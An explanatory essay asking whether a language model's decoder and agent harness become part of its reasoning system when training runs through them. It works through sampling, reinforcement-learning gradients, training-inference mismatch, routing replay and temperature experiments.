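# Does training a model with its decoder and harness make them part of the system that reasons?

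## The network, the decoder and the harness

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Given some text, the network computes a score for every possible next fragment. Other software turns these scores into words, ends the writing and carries out any commands the words contain.

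That other software has two layers. The decoder picks each fragment and ends the generation. The harness is the program around the model. It builds the model's input, runs tools such as a search engine or a command line when the model's output calls for them, and returns the results. Programmers write both layers as ordinary code, together called the control code. Developers now train many reasoning models with the control code running, so training adapts the weights to it. This raises the question of whether the control code is part of the system that reasons or only supports it.

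### From context to token

Language models read and write tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace a single step. The text so far, the context, enters the network as a list of token numbers. The network's layers compute a vector (a list of numbers) for each position, and because each position can take in information from earlier ones, the vector at the last position reflects the whole context. A final block of weights then compares that last vector, *h*, with a learned vector *w* for every token in the vocabulary. The score for token *i* is

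$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

where *b* is a learned offset. These scores are the logits. They concern the next token only. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10<sup>94</sup> different continuations of 20 tokens, and at no point does the network score them as wholes.

The weights' share of the step ends with the logits. Hydari and Iqbal stress that this computation involves no chance: the same weights, context and numerical conditions give the same logits, and a standard network does not secretly try out several lines of reasoning and choose among them. What follows uses no learned numbers at all. Code converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

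$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

in which *T* is the temperature, a number the operator sets. Dividing by a high temperature pushes the probabilities closer together, and dividing by a low one concentrates them on the leading token. The sampler then picks one token. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, takes a pseudo-random number in that range, and selects the token whose stretch of the line contains it. The decoder appends this token to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text.

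Suppose a model has just written the result of a sum, and only three tokens could come next. Their logits are 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Wait | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| But | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Suppose the pseudo-random number is 0.70. At temperature 1, "So" covers the line up to 0.665 and "Wait" covers 0.665 to 0.910, so the sampler picks "Wait". At temperature 0.5, "So" covers the line up to 0.867, so the sampler picks "So" with the same number. The choice matters because reasoning models often check their work again after "Wait", which *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes as one of the words that open another round of checking. The network does the same computation in both cases at this step, but everything may differ from the next step on because the network is then working from a different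 text.

Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most likely token, here "So". In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting the temperature to zero selects greedy decoding. Other settings truncate the distribution by removing the least likely tokens before the draw and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens. With *k* = 2 and temperature 1, "But" is removed and the probabilities of the other two tokens rise to 0.731 and 0.269. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability.

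According to Luo and Chen, a sampler applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, so the settings interact. In the example, a top-p of 0.8 keeps two tokens at temperature 1 but only one at temperature 0.5, where sampling becomes greedy decoding. They cite temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 as the recommended settings for the thinking mode of Qwen3, a family of open models. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p, under the name nucleus sampling, after finding that text chosen for maximum likelihood turns bland or falls into loops, and that the long tail of improbable tokens is unreliable.

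Stopping works in a similar way. The vocabulary contains a special end token, and the network computes a logit for it as for any other token. When the end token is drawn, generation stops because the decoder checks each new token against a list of stop tokens and exits the loop when it finds a match. vLLM can also be set to ignore the end token, to block it until the text reaches a minimum length, or to cut the text off at a maximum length, even mid-sentence.

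### From text to tool

A tool call starts as more text from the model, naming a tool and its arguments in an agreed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own," so some other program has to act on that text.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before the network computes anything, the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The token loop runs and produces a call to the tool "shell" with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, appends the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to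 the network. The cycle repeats until the output contains a message for the user and no further tool call. If the conversation grows past a set length, the harness swaps it for a shorter substitute, and the network works from that afterwards.

Before a tool call can be executed, code called a parser has to find it in the output text. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists different parsers for different model families because the families write their calls in different formats. In its automatic mode, the network and sampler run without format constraints and the parser extracts what it can from the raw text, so the arguments may be malformed. In other modes, the decoder enforces the format during generation, which guarantees that the arguments have the right structure. Either the harness or the decoder can therefore be responsible for getting a structured call from the model, and the line between them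 is partly a matter of engineering convenience.

Engineers have only recently tried to define the harness carefully. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters the context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight functional components and illustrates them with an agent that researches questions in a web browser.

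Four of their components determine what the agent can do. Orchestration and planning breaks the question into stages and controls when the search ends. Context and memory selects which pages and notes reach the model, and tool and action interfaces let it search or extract text from a PDF. Operational knowledge is a set of standing instructions, such as to prefer primary sources. Two more components restrict the agent. Sandboxing confines it to certain websites and one project folder, and the permission model requires the user's approval before the agent signs in anywhere or uploads a file. Verification, evaluation and observability checks the agent's claims and logs its actions. The last component, execution runtime and lifecycle management, handles checkpoints, retries and time limits.

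Gertler and colleagues drew this scheme mostly from coding agents, and they present its wider use as a hypothesis. Their definition of the harness excludes the weights, the environment the agent works on, and the internal state of each model call. The sampler is therefore not among the eight components, so the decoder needs separate treatment here. They also concede that the boundary "is not always sharp" because developers train models with particular harnesses.

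### Attempts, rewards and updates

The older way to train a model for a task is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate recorded text, such as a person's worked solution or a transcript from a stronger model. The network computes probabilities for each next token in the recording, and the update shifts the weights to make the recorded token more likely. Because the continuation is already recorded, training doesn't need a sampler to draw tokens or a harness to run tools.

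Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. One complete attempt, from prompt to reward, is an episode. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the decoder might generate eight solutions, which differ because the sampler draws tokens at random. If the task calls for tools, the harness runs them during the attempt and adds their results to the context. A program then scores each finished solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes these "verifiable" rewards, which come from automatic checkers or from running the submitted code and are often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

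The update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the average for the same problem, as *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) describes. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25. The update makes the tokens in the two right solutions more likely, because their reward is above average, and the tokens in the six wrong ones less likely, because theirs is below. The model then generates new attempts with the updated weights. When all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the problem gives no learning signal, as *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out.

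The feedback is coarse. In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a model wrongly answers "21", and training moves it away from the whole attempt without locating the faulty step. The network, the sampler, the stopping rule and any tools jointly produce the rewarded outcome, but the update changes only the weights, even when the control code contributed to the success or failure.

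Imitation training can also depend on the decoder. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Is it RL or Data?* compares with reinforcement learning, a sampler generates solutions, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the model learns to imitate them. The update is ordinary imitation, but the text being imitated depends partly on the decoder used to generate it.

### Needing, fitting and being a part

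One thing can need another, be adapted to it, or have it as a part. These relations often occur together in a working machine, so they are easy to confuse, but each can hold without the others.

A candle needs air to burn, but the air is not part of the candle, and nobody made the candle to suit the air of one particular room. A network needs control code in at least this sense. Without a decoder, its logits never become a token, and without a harness, a tool call remains a line of text. The choice of control code also affects how well the model performs. When Luo and Chen had the decoder block 17 words that open a new round of checking, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition fell by 14 percentage points from 72%. Gertler and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a test of reproducing research results with a harness built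 for that test, and 6.7% with a general-purpose one.

Gaps like these are evidence that a model depends on its harness, but not yet that it has adapted to the harness. A harness built for a task could help any model, including one that had never run in it.

Leather boots and their wearer's feet adapt to each other. Over months the leather moulds to the feet, so the boots fit other people less well, and the skin thickens where the boots rub. This is co-adaptation, because each works better with its partner than with a substitute, but it doesn't make the feet part of the boots. Anthropic claims that its own models have adapted to certain tools, somewhat as the leather adapts to the feet. For a few common tools, it publishes descriptions that it calls "trained-in", because it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly those formats. It reports that Claude calls these tools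 more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. It gives no figures for this and doesn't say how much of the training was imitation and how much was reinforcement learning.

One thing can be part of another even if the two were never adjusted to each other. A factory makes bicycle chains to a standard size for thousands of bicycles, and a chain becomes part of a particular bicycle when a mechanic puts it on, even though nobody adjusted it to that bicycle.

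A part must be part of some whole, and discussions of harnesses tend to switch between two wholes, the agent and whatever does the reasoning. De Macedo compares the model to a draught horse, the harness to the tack that ties it to the cart, and the agent to the harnessed horse. The collar is part of the harnessed horse but not part of the horse. Similarly, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent as "not the foundation model alone, but a coupled system" of model and harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, assigns reasoning entirely to the language model and leaves execution and memory to the harness. The two descriptions are compatible, since a harness could be part of the agent without being part of whatever does the reasoning. Neither settles whether the decoder is part of what reasons. The decoder is harder to exclude than the harness,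 because it selects every token in a written chain of reasoning.

The whole in dispute is the implementing system, meaning the physical system whose causal organisation realises a given computation, here the model's reasoning. The integration argument places the control code inside it:

Training has adjusted the weights to suit the control code, and developers have adjusted the control code to suit the weights, so each works better with the other than with a substitute. The control code is therefore part of the physical system that implements the model's reasoning.

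The first sentence is a factual claim, and experiments can test both halves. As the boots example shows, the second sentence follows from the first only with a further premise about when mutual adjustment makes one thing part of another. Whether any such premise is true depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

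## How reinforcement learning fits the weights to a sampler

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to raise the average reward of the texts the model produces with a particular sampler. The same weights produce different texts with another sampler, and the average reward is different, so the best weights for one sampler may not be the best for another.

### The objective and its gradient

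Let θ stand for the weights, *D* for the decoder and *H* for the harness. For any prompt *x*, the three together determine how likely each possible finished text *y* is, and a checker gives each text a reward *R*(*x*, *y*). Training looks for the θ with the highest expected reward:

$$J(\theta; D, H) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} P_{\theta,D,H}(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training prompts. Training changes only θ, but the formula has to include *D* and *H* because the probability of a text depends on all three.

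To raise *J*, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises *J* fastest. The sampler makes this hard to get because, as the weights change, its output either stays the same or jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow. In the earlier example with the tokens "So", "Wait" and "But", the pseudo-random number 0.70 picked "Wait" because "So" covered the line only up to 0.665. If a small change to the weights moved that boundary to 0.666, the sampler would still pick "Wait". If a larger change moved it past 0.70, the output would jump to "So".

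The policy gradient avoids the problem by working with the probability of a text instead of the text itself. The derivative of log *P* is the derivative of *P* divided by *P*, so ∇*P* = *P* ∇log *P*. Putting this into the formula for *J* gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log q_{\theta,D}(y_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

where *c<sub>t</sub>* is the context before token *t*, and *q* is the probability of the token after the sampler has applied its temperature and truncation. The sum covers only the tokens that the sampler drew. A tool's output can affect the reward too, but once the model has made the call, the probability of that output no longer depends on the weights, so its term drops out. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, start from the same formula for text without tool calls. Since it is an average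 over texts the model writes itself, training can estimate it from a batch of attempts.

Suppose the sampler drew "Wait" at temperature 1, with probability 0.245. The log probability of "Wait" rises by 0.755 (one minus 0.245) for each unit added to its own logit, and falls by 0.665 and 0.090 for each unit added to the logits of "So" and "But". Training multiplies these three numbers by a small step size and by the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If the solution was right and a quarter of the group's solutions were right, the advantage is 0.75, so training raises the logit of "Wait" and lowers the other two. The learner then works back through the network's layers to find the weight changes that produce this shift.

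The sampler determines which texts can receive a reward, even though no gradient passes through it. With a top-k of 2, no attempt can continue with "But" at this point, so training provides no evidence of whether "But" leads to the right answer. In the extreme case of greedy decoding, the model writes the same solution every time, so every attempt gets exactly the average reward and the update is zero. This kind of training therefore needs a sampler that draws at random, even if the finished model will run greedily.

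### How the best weights depend on the sampler

If a task has 1,000 two-way choices that must all be right, and the right token's logit is always 9 higher than the wrong token's, then the chance of a wrong pick at each choice is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>9/*T*</sup>) at temperature *T*. Small differences in this chance add up over a long text.

| Temperature | Chance of a wrong pick at one choice | Chance that all 1,000 picks are right |
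|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0003% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.012% | 88% |
| 1.3 | 0.098% | 37% |

At temperature 0.7, further training can barely raise the success rate. At 1.3, the same small increase in every margin raises it about 76 times as much, so training favors wider margins much more strongly. Reaching 99.7% at 1.3 would require a margin of about 16.7.

Training can fit a network to a sampler's temperature simply by rescaling some of its weights. If training multiplied the final block's learned vectors and offsets by 1.3, every logit would also be multiplied by 1.3, and a sampler at temperature 1.3 would then produce the same probabilities as it did before at temperature 1. Rescaling can't exactly reproduce truncation or greedy decoding, because the softmax function never gives a token a probability of zero.

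Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the right token's logit is only 0.5 above that of the single alternative. Greedy decoding always succeeds with these weights because it picks the token with the higher logit. At temperature 1, the right token has a probability of 0.62, so the chance of picking it ten times in a row is about 0.9%. Reinforcement learning at temperature 1, with eight attempts per problem, would find no success in 93% of its groups and would learn nothing from them. It would use the rare successes to widen the margins, and a margin of about 4.5 would raise the success rate to 90%. Wider margins would not improve greedy decoding, since it already succeeds every time.

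A sampler can also hide a fault. Suppose a model reaches a state in which it repeats its last sentence with probability 0.6 and moves on with probability 0.4. At temperature 1 it moves on after 2.5 draws on average, and the chance of twenty or more repeats is about 1 in 27,000. The fault costs a sentence or two and rarely changes the answer, so training barely penalises it. Under greedy decoding the same model never moves on, because repeating is always the more likely choice. A top-p of 0.6 or less would trap it too. (In a real model the probabilities would shift as the repeated text piled up in the context, perhaps in favour of yet more repetition.)

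These conflicts would disappear if the network could give a right token a probability of practically 1 at every step, because those weights would be best under every sampler. But the same weights have to handle a huge variety of contexts, training stops after a limited number of updates, and many contexts have several good continuations. Training therefore falls short of this at some steps, and the sampler affects which ones.

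Developers can also train explicitly for a procedure that runs the model several times. In best-of-*N* selection, the control code collects *N* attempts and a checker keeps the best one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the selected one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, provided the checker can recognise a right answer. One set of weights might always solve half of the problems and never the other half, while another might solve every problem three times out of ten. With one attempt per problem, the first set solves 50% and the second 30%, but with eight attempts the first still solves 50% and the second solves 94%. Training for the selected answer multiplies the ordinary gradient for each problem by *N*(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>, which for *N* = 8 is 3.8 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.06 when *p* is 0.5. This training therefore concentrates on problems that the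 model rarely solves and does little to make fairly reliable solutions more reliable.

### When two programs run the same weights

The policy gradient calculation requires the probability with which the sampler picked each token, but in practice the learner often has the wrong value. Generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so most training systems use two programs. A sampling engine such as vLLM writes the attempts quickly, and a separate learner runs the network again over the finished texts to compute the update. Both load the same weights, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that their probabilities can still differ greatly. For some tokens the sampling engine computed a probability of 1 and the learner a probability of 0.

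The disagreement starts with rounding. Many systems store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. In BF16 the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. The order of addition affects the result, and the two programs add in different orders because their engineers optimised them for different jobs. The order can also depend on how many other requests the engine is handling. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines one sentence written by Qwen3-8B on a competition problem. The two programs nearly agreed at almost every position, but after "The problem states" the sampling engine wrote "that", while the learner's most likely token was a colon and a line break.

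Reinforcement learning is on-policy when the texts come from the same distribution that the update adjusts, and off-policy when they come from another one. Yao and colleagues pointed out that training assumed to be on-policy had actually been off-policy. If μ is the distribution that produced the texts and π is the one the learner computes, the learner averages *R* ∇log π over texts drawn from μ. The result is not the gradient of either the sampler's or the learner's expected reward.

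Statistics offers a correction, the importance ratio. The learner multiplies each text's contribution by

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

so that a text counts double if the learner gives it twice the probability that the sampling engine did. On average this restores the correct gradient for π. The trouble is the product. If the learner's probability were 0.1% higher at every token, the ratio for a text of 10,000 tokens would be about 22,000, and that one text would swamp the rest of the batch. Errors in both directions partly cancel, but the spread still grows with length. Qi and colleagues measured this on texts from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that under BF16 the mismatch grew exponentially worse in longer responses.

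Developers therefore limit the ratio. Yao and colleagues compute it separately for each token and cap it at a constant, which keeps the updates small but leaves some bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out another weakness of computing a ratio for each token. The ratio corrects the choice of the next token given the text so far, but it doesn't correct for the fact that the sampling engine also produced that earlier text. The alternative is to compute one ratio for the whole text and discard the text if the ratio is too large. This leaves less bias, but it slows learning because the ratios vary so much.

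Qi and colleagues compared these remedies on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so any sound method should reach near-perfect training accuracy. In BF16, GRPO, the common method that compares each attempt with its group's average, peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before its accuracy fell. With capped token ratios, accuracy peaked at 82% and 88%, then collapsed again. Discarding whole texts kept training stable and raised accuracy to 95%.

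They then changed the number format. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but it covers a smaller range and distinguishes values eight times as finely. With both programs in FP16, the mismatch over whole texts was about 24 times smaller. Plain policy-gradient training reached 99% with the basic importance ratio and none of the other patches. The improvement came from the agreement between the two programs, not simply from FP16 making the model better at mathematics. Before any further training, the model scored 22.6% in BF16 and 20.1% in FP16 on a 2024 competition, with answers limited to 8,000 tokens. Keeping the learner in BF16 and running the sampling engine at 32-bit precision also stopped the collapse, but generation took nearly three times as long.

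*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives even more direct evidence, because it removes the mismatch altogether. It introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose probabilities match the learner's to the last bit, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. With vLLM, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With VeXact, it reached 0.753 and was still rising. In the first ten steps of training a smaller model with vLLM, 17.3% of the tokens' probabilities moved in the wrong direction, down after a good attempt or up after a bad one. With VeXact, none did. Combining capped token ratios with the rejection of badly mismatched texts came close to the VeXact result, so exact agreement isn't the only way to keep training stable.

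These collapses are failures of the training procedure, in which the learner computes an update for one distribution while the texts come from another. They do not show that finished weights work only in the engine that trained them. Qi and colleagues do argue that there is a "deployment gap", meaning that weights that are optimal for the learner's probabilities need not be optimal for the sampling engine that users will run. As evidence they cite the best stable BF16 method, which reached 34% on the 2024 competition, against 39% with FP16. But that method also learned more slowly, so the five-point difference can't all be attributed to a mismatch at deployment.

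### Replaying the discrete choices

Rounding does the most damage where a small difference flips a yes-or-no choice. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied at the cut-off, a rounding error can change which one processes the token.

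Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model answer 2,048 mathematics problems and then ran the same texts through the learner. The sampling engine and the learner disagreed on about 10% of the routing choices, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. To remedy this, they record the experts that the sampling engine used and make the learner use the same ones. The learner still computes how much each chosen expert contributes itself, so the gradient can adjust the router.

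Replaying the routing halved the gap between the two programs' probabilities, leaving it close to the gap for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts. In one set of runs, ordinary training crashed at step 60 with a best average of 62.2% on four mathematics benchmarks. Capping the token ratios delayed the crash to step 105 and raised the best average to 66.2%. With replay, training ran to its planned end at step 180 and reached 71.8%. In a software-engineering task with many tool calls, replay prevented a crash at step 90 and raised the score from 31.8% to 38.6%. Replay slowed training by 3.45%.

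Other developers have adopted the technique. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls it crucial for stable training, and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) ranks it as the most important change specific to mixture models. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes it from a related method that replays the learner's own earlier routing. That method helps when the weights have changed since the attempt, but it doesn't remove the disagreement between the two programs.

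Later work tries either to remove the disagreement at its source or to tolerate it. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system in which both programs run matching arithmetic and assign identical probabilities, but it runs slower and supports only certain models. The industry's preference for lower-precision number formats makes such agreement harder to reach. In *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), a study of training with 8-bit numbers, running everything in BF16 gave about a tenth of the mismatch of any 8-bit set-up on a model without experts. BF16 is therefore the more accurate option in that study, although it was the source of the mismatch in Qi and colleagues' experiments. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that exact equality would slow the programs too much, and proposes explicit limits on how far they may differ. It also observes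 that the usual notation names a model's behaviour by its weights alone, which hides the fact that several programs run those weights during the model's life.

A harness can cause a similar fault without any rounding when it shortens a long conversation. If the learner then scores the model's next step against the full conversation, it computes the probability of each token in a different context from the one the model sampled it in. *RTPO* (2026) shows that this biases the update, and that the bias gets worse in later turns as the harness leaves out more of the history.

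### Truncation and the sampling mask

Truncation creates a mismatch that greater numerical precision cannot remove, because the sampler draws only from the tokens it has kept, while a learner that ignores the truncation computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers wanted to keep truncation during training because it stops very unlikely tokens from entering the attempts and becoming targets for learning. Their method, Keep Sampling Mask, saves the list of tokens kept at each step and has the learner apply the same list. They say this kept the model's language consistent during training, but they give no figures for its effect.

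Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, work out what goes wrong without the mask. Under ordinary sampling, adding the same constant to every advantage makes no difference on average, because the token probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so equal pushes on every drawn token cancel out. Under truncation, the pushes no longer cancel. With top-k 2, the sampler draws "So", "Wait" and "But" with probabilities 0.731, 0.269 and 0, while the learner uses 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A constant advantage of +1 then moves the three logits, on average, in proportion to the differences between these probabilities, which are +0.066, +0.024 and −0.090. The update favours the tokens the sampler kept, although the rewards did not. A constant of −1 reverses the signs and raises the logit of "But", the token the sampler removed.

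Training often counts every token equally, and wrong attempts tend to be longer, so the average advantage per token can be negative even though the advantages within a group add up to zero. Suppose a right solution has 100 tokens with an advantage of +0.5 each, and a wrong one has 300 tokens with −0.5 each. The average over all 400 tokens is −0.25. This negative constant flattens the distribution step by step and moves probability towards the tokens that truncation removes. In a run on a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% at the start to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. When the learner applied the mask, accuracy was 69.2% after 100 steps.

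The importance ratio, the learner's probability divided by the sampler's, hardly helps. For every kept token, this ratio equals the total probability of the kept tokens (0.910 in the example), so multiplying by it shrinks the unwanted push slightly without changing its direction. Wang and colleagues found that 98% of the effect remained. If the engine reports probabilities from before truncation, as vLLM does by default, the ratio is 1 and has no effect.

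Applying the mask removes the push. When the sampler draws "Wait", the masked update raises its logit by 0.731 times the advantage and step size, lowers that of "So" by the same amount, and leaves that of "But" unchanged. For a sampler with a temperature other than 1, the equivalent correction is to divide the learner's logits by the same temperature. Some developers avoid the problem by sampling from the full vocabulary. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* (2026), for example, use temperature 1 without truncation. But Wang and colleagues found that, of 55 frameworks and training recipes that disclosed their sampler, seven truncated the vocabulary or changed the temperature without any correction.

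The mask affects whether training fits the weights to a sampler, because with it the learner optimises exactly the truncated distribution. Training does not directly adjust the logits of removed tokens, and lowering them would bring no direct benefit because the sampler will remove those tokens anyway. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the kept tokens held about 99% of the probability on average. Without truncation, about ten in every thousand tokens drawn from such a model would be ones the sampler normally removes. Many would be harmless, but training would have done little to make them so.

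One comparison in the same work suggests that the reverse switch, from training without truncation to sampling with it, does little harm to accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for ten steps in several ways and tested every version with the truncated sampler. Truncated training without a correction lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%, while truncated training with the mask raised it to 84.2% and training on the full vocabulary raised it to 84.0%. Ten steps are few, though, and all versions started from a model that had already spent twenty steps in uncorrected truncated training, so part of the gain may have been recovery from that training.

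### Older results on learning through an approximation

Statisticians encountered this dependence long before language models existed. A Markov random field models many variables that influence each other, such as neighbouring pixels in a noisy image. Computing its exact predictions can take impossibly long, so researchers use faster approximate algorithms. They can use the same approximation both to fit the model's parameters to data and to make predictions with the fitted parameters.

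Wainwright (2006) proved in *Estimating the "Wrong" Graphical Model* that the two errors can offset each other. Suppose a variable equals 1 in 70% of the data, but the approximate algorithm computes 80% when given the true parameters. Fitting with that algorithm selects parameters for which it computes 70%. These parameters are wrong, and remain wrong with unlimited data, but the algorithm computes the right frequency from them. Wainwright tested this on a grid of 64 variables observed through noise, with signal strengths between 0 and 1. Up to a strength of about 0.40, the approximate algorithm predicted better with the wrong parameters than with the true ones. Above that, the true parameters did slightly better, because predictions depend less on the model when the observations are clear.

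As with a decoder, parameters can be right for a particular procedure without being right on their own. But the cases differ because Wainwright's algorithm computes probabilities without random sampling, and his fitting method matches frequencies in data instead of maximizing rewards.

Training can fail even when it uses the same approximation as prediction. Kulesza and Pereira (2007), in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, built two small problems where this happens. In one, a program must label three linked variables, and the best valid labelling scores 4. Their approximate algorithm may also give each variable half of one label and half of another. This invalid answer scores (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5, so the algorithm chooses it. Kulesza and Pereira show that no choice of weights lets the algorithm label all the training examples correctly, although an exact algorithm can do so with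 every weight equal to 1. A decoder can make success impossible in the same way, for instance if its truncation always removes a token that every right answer needs.

In their other problem, good weights exist but training moves away from them. The exact prediction depends on the sign of α + β, while the approximate algorithm in effect computes the sign of α + 1.089β. With the weights (1, −1), the approximate algorithm gets both training examples right. The researchers trained the weights with the perceptron, a simple rule that corrects them after each wrong prediction and assumes that predictions are exact. Each pass through the two examples moved the weights by (−0.05, +0.05), directly away from the solution, and would do so forever. These updates led toward weights that work with the exact algorithm but fail with the approximate one. The updates that moved Qwen tokens in the wrong direction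 under vLLM have a similar cause, because that update rule also assumed different probabilities from those used by the program that produced the output.

Kulesza and Pereira note that a slow search through all possible weights would have found the solution, because it would have tested each candidate with the approximate algorithm. The policy gradient shares some of this advantage because it scores texts that the sampler actually produced, but only if the learner also uses the sampler's actual probabilities. Kulesza and Pereira also prove that some pairings of a learning algorithm with an approximate algorithm are safe. The perceptron, when paired with the half-label algorithm, makes a limited number of mistakes if some set of weights lets that algorithm label every example correctly and by a clear margin.

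## What happens when the sampling settings change

If training fits a model's weights to a particular sampler, the model should do worse with a different one. Anyone who runs an open model can test this, because the temperature and truncation rule can be set in each request. But the tests so far mostly compare common settings with uncommon ones, without establishing which sampler each model was trained with. A loss of accuracy may therefore come from a mismatch with training or from settings that would harm almost any model.

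### Raising the temperature

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) ran thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Most default settings lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so 1.3 is somewhat above the normal range. At each temperature, every model made three attempts at 50 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test and 50 harder multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The prompts, length limits and the program that read the answers stayed the same.

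Six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro between 0.7 and 1.3 without truncation. The other seven lost at most 10. Some examples from both groups:

| Model | MMLU-Pro at 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% |

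On GSM8K, where solutions are about half as long, only two models' scores dropped sharply. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a small chance of a wrong pick at each token adds up over a long text.

At 1.3, the share of the six fragile models' attempts that ran into the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share with a wrong answer fell or stayed flat. In typical cases from Llama-3.1-8B, the text starts sensibly but turns into a string of unrelated words partway through and continues that way until it reaches the limit. When attempts at 1.3 did reach a proper answer, three of the six models were within two points of their greedy accuracy on the same questions, and the other three were 4 to 16 points below it.

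Truncation recovered almost all of the loss. On Llama-3.1-8B at 1.3, averaged over several levels of numerical precision, plain sampling scored 7.0% on MMLU-Pro, top-p 16.0%, top-k 26.8% and min-p 39.5%. A rule called top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, scored 48.8%. Plain sampling at 0.7 had scored 47.8%. Top-p did worst because La Rosa applied it after the temperature. At 1.3 it needs many more tokens to reach its 95%, which lets some of the junk back in. Applying top-p first raised its score to 37.5%. On each of the four fragile models that ran with truncation, the best rule brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. (La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the scores, which flatters it a little.)

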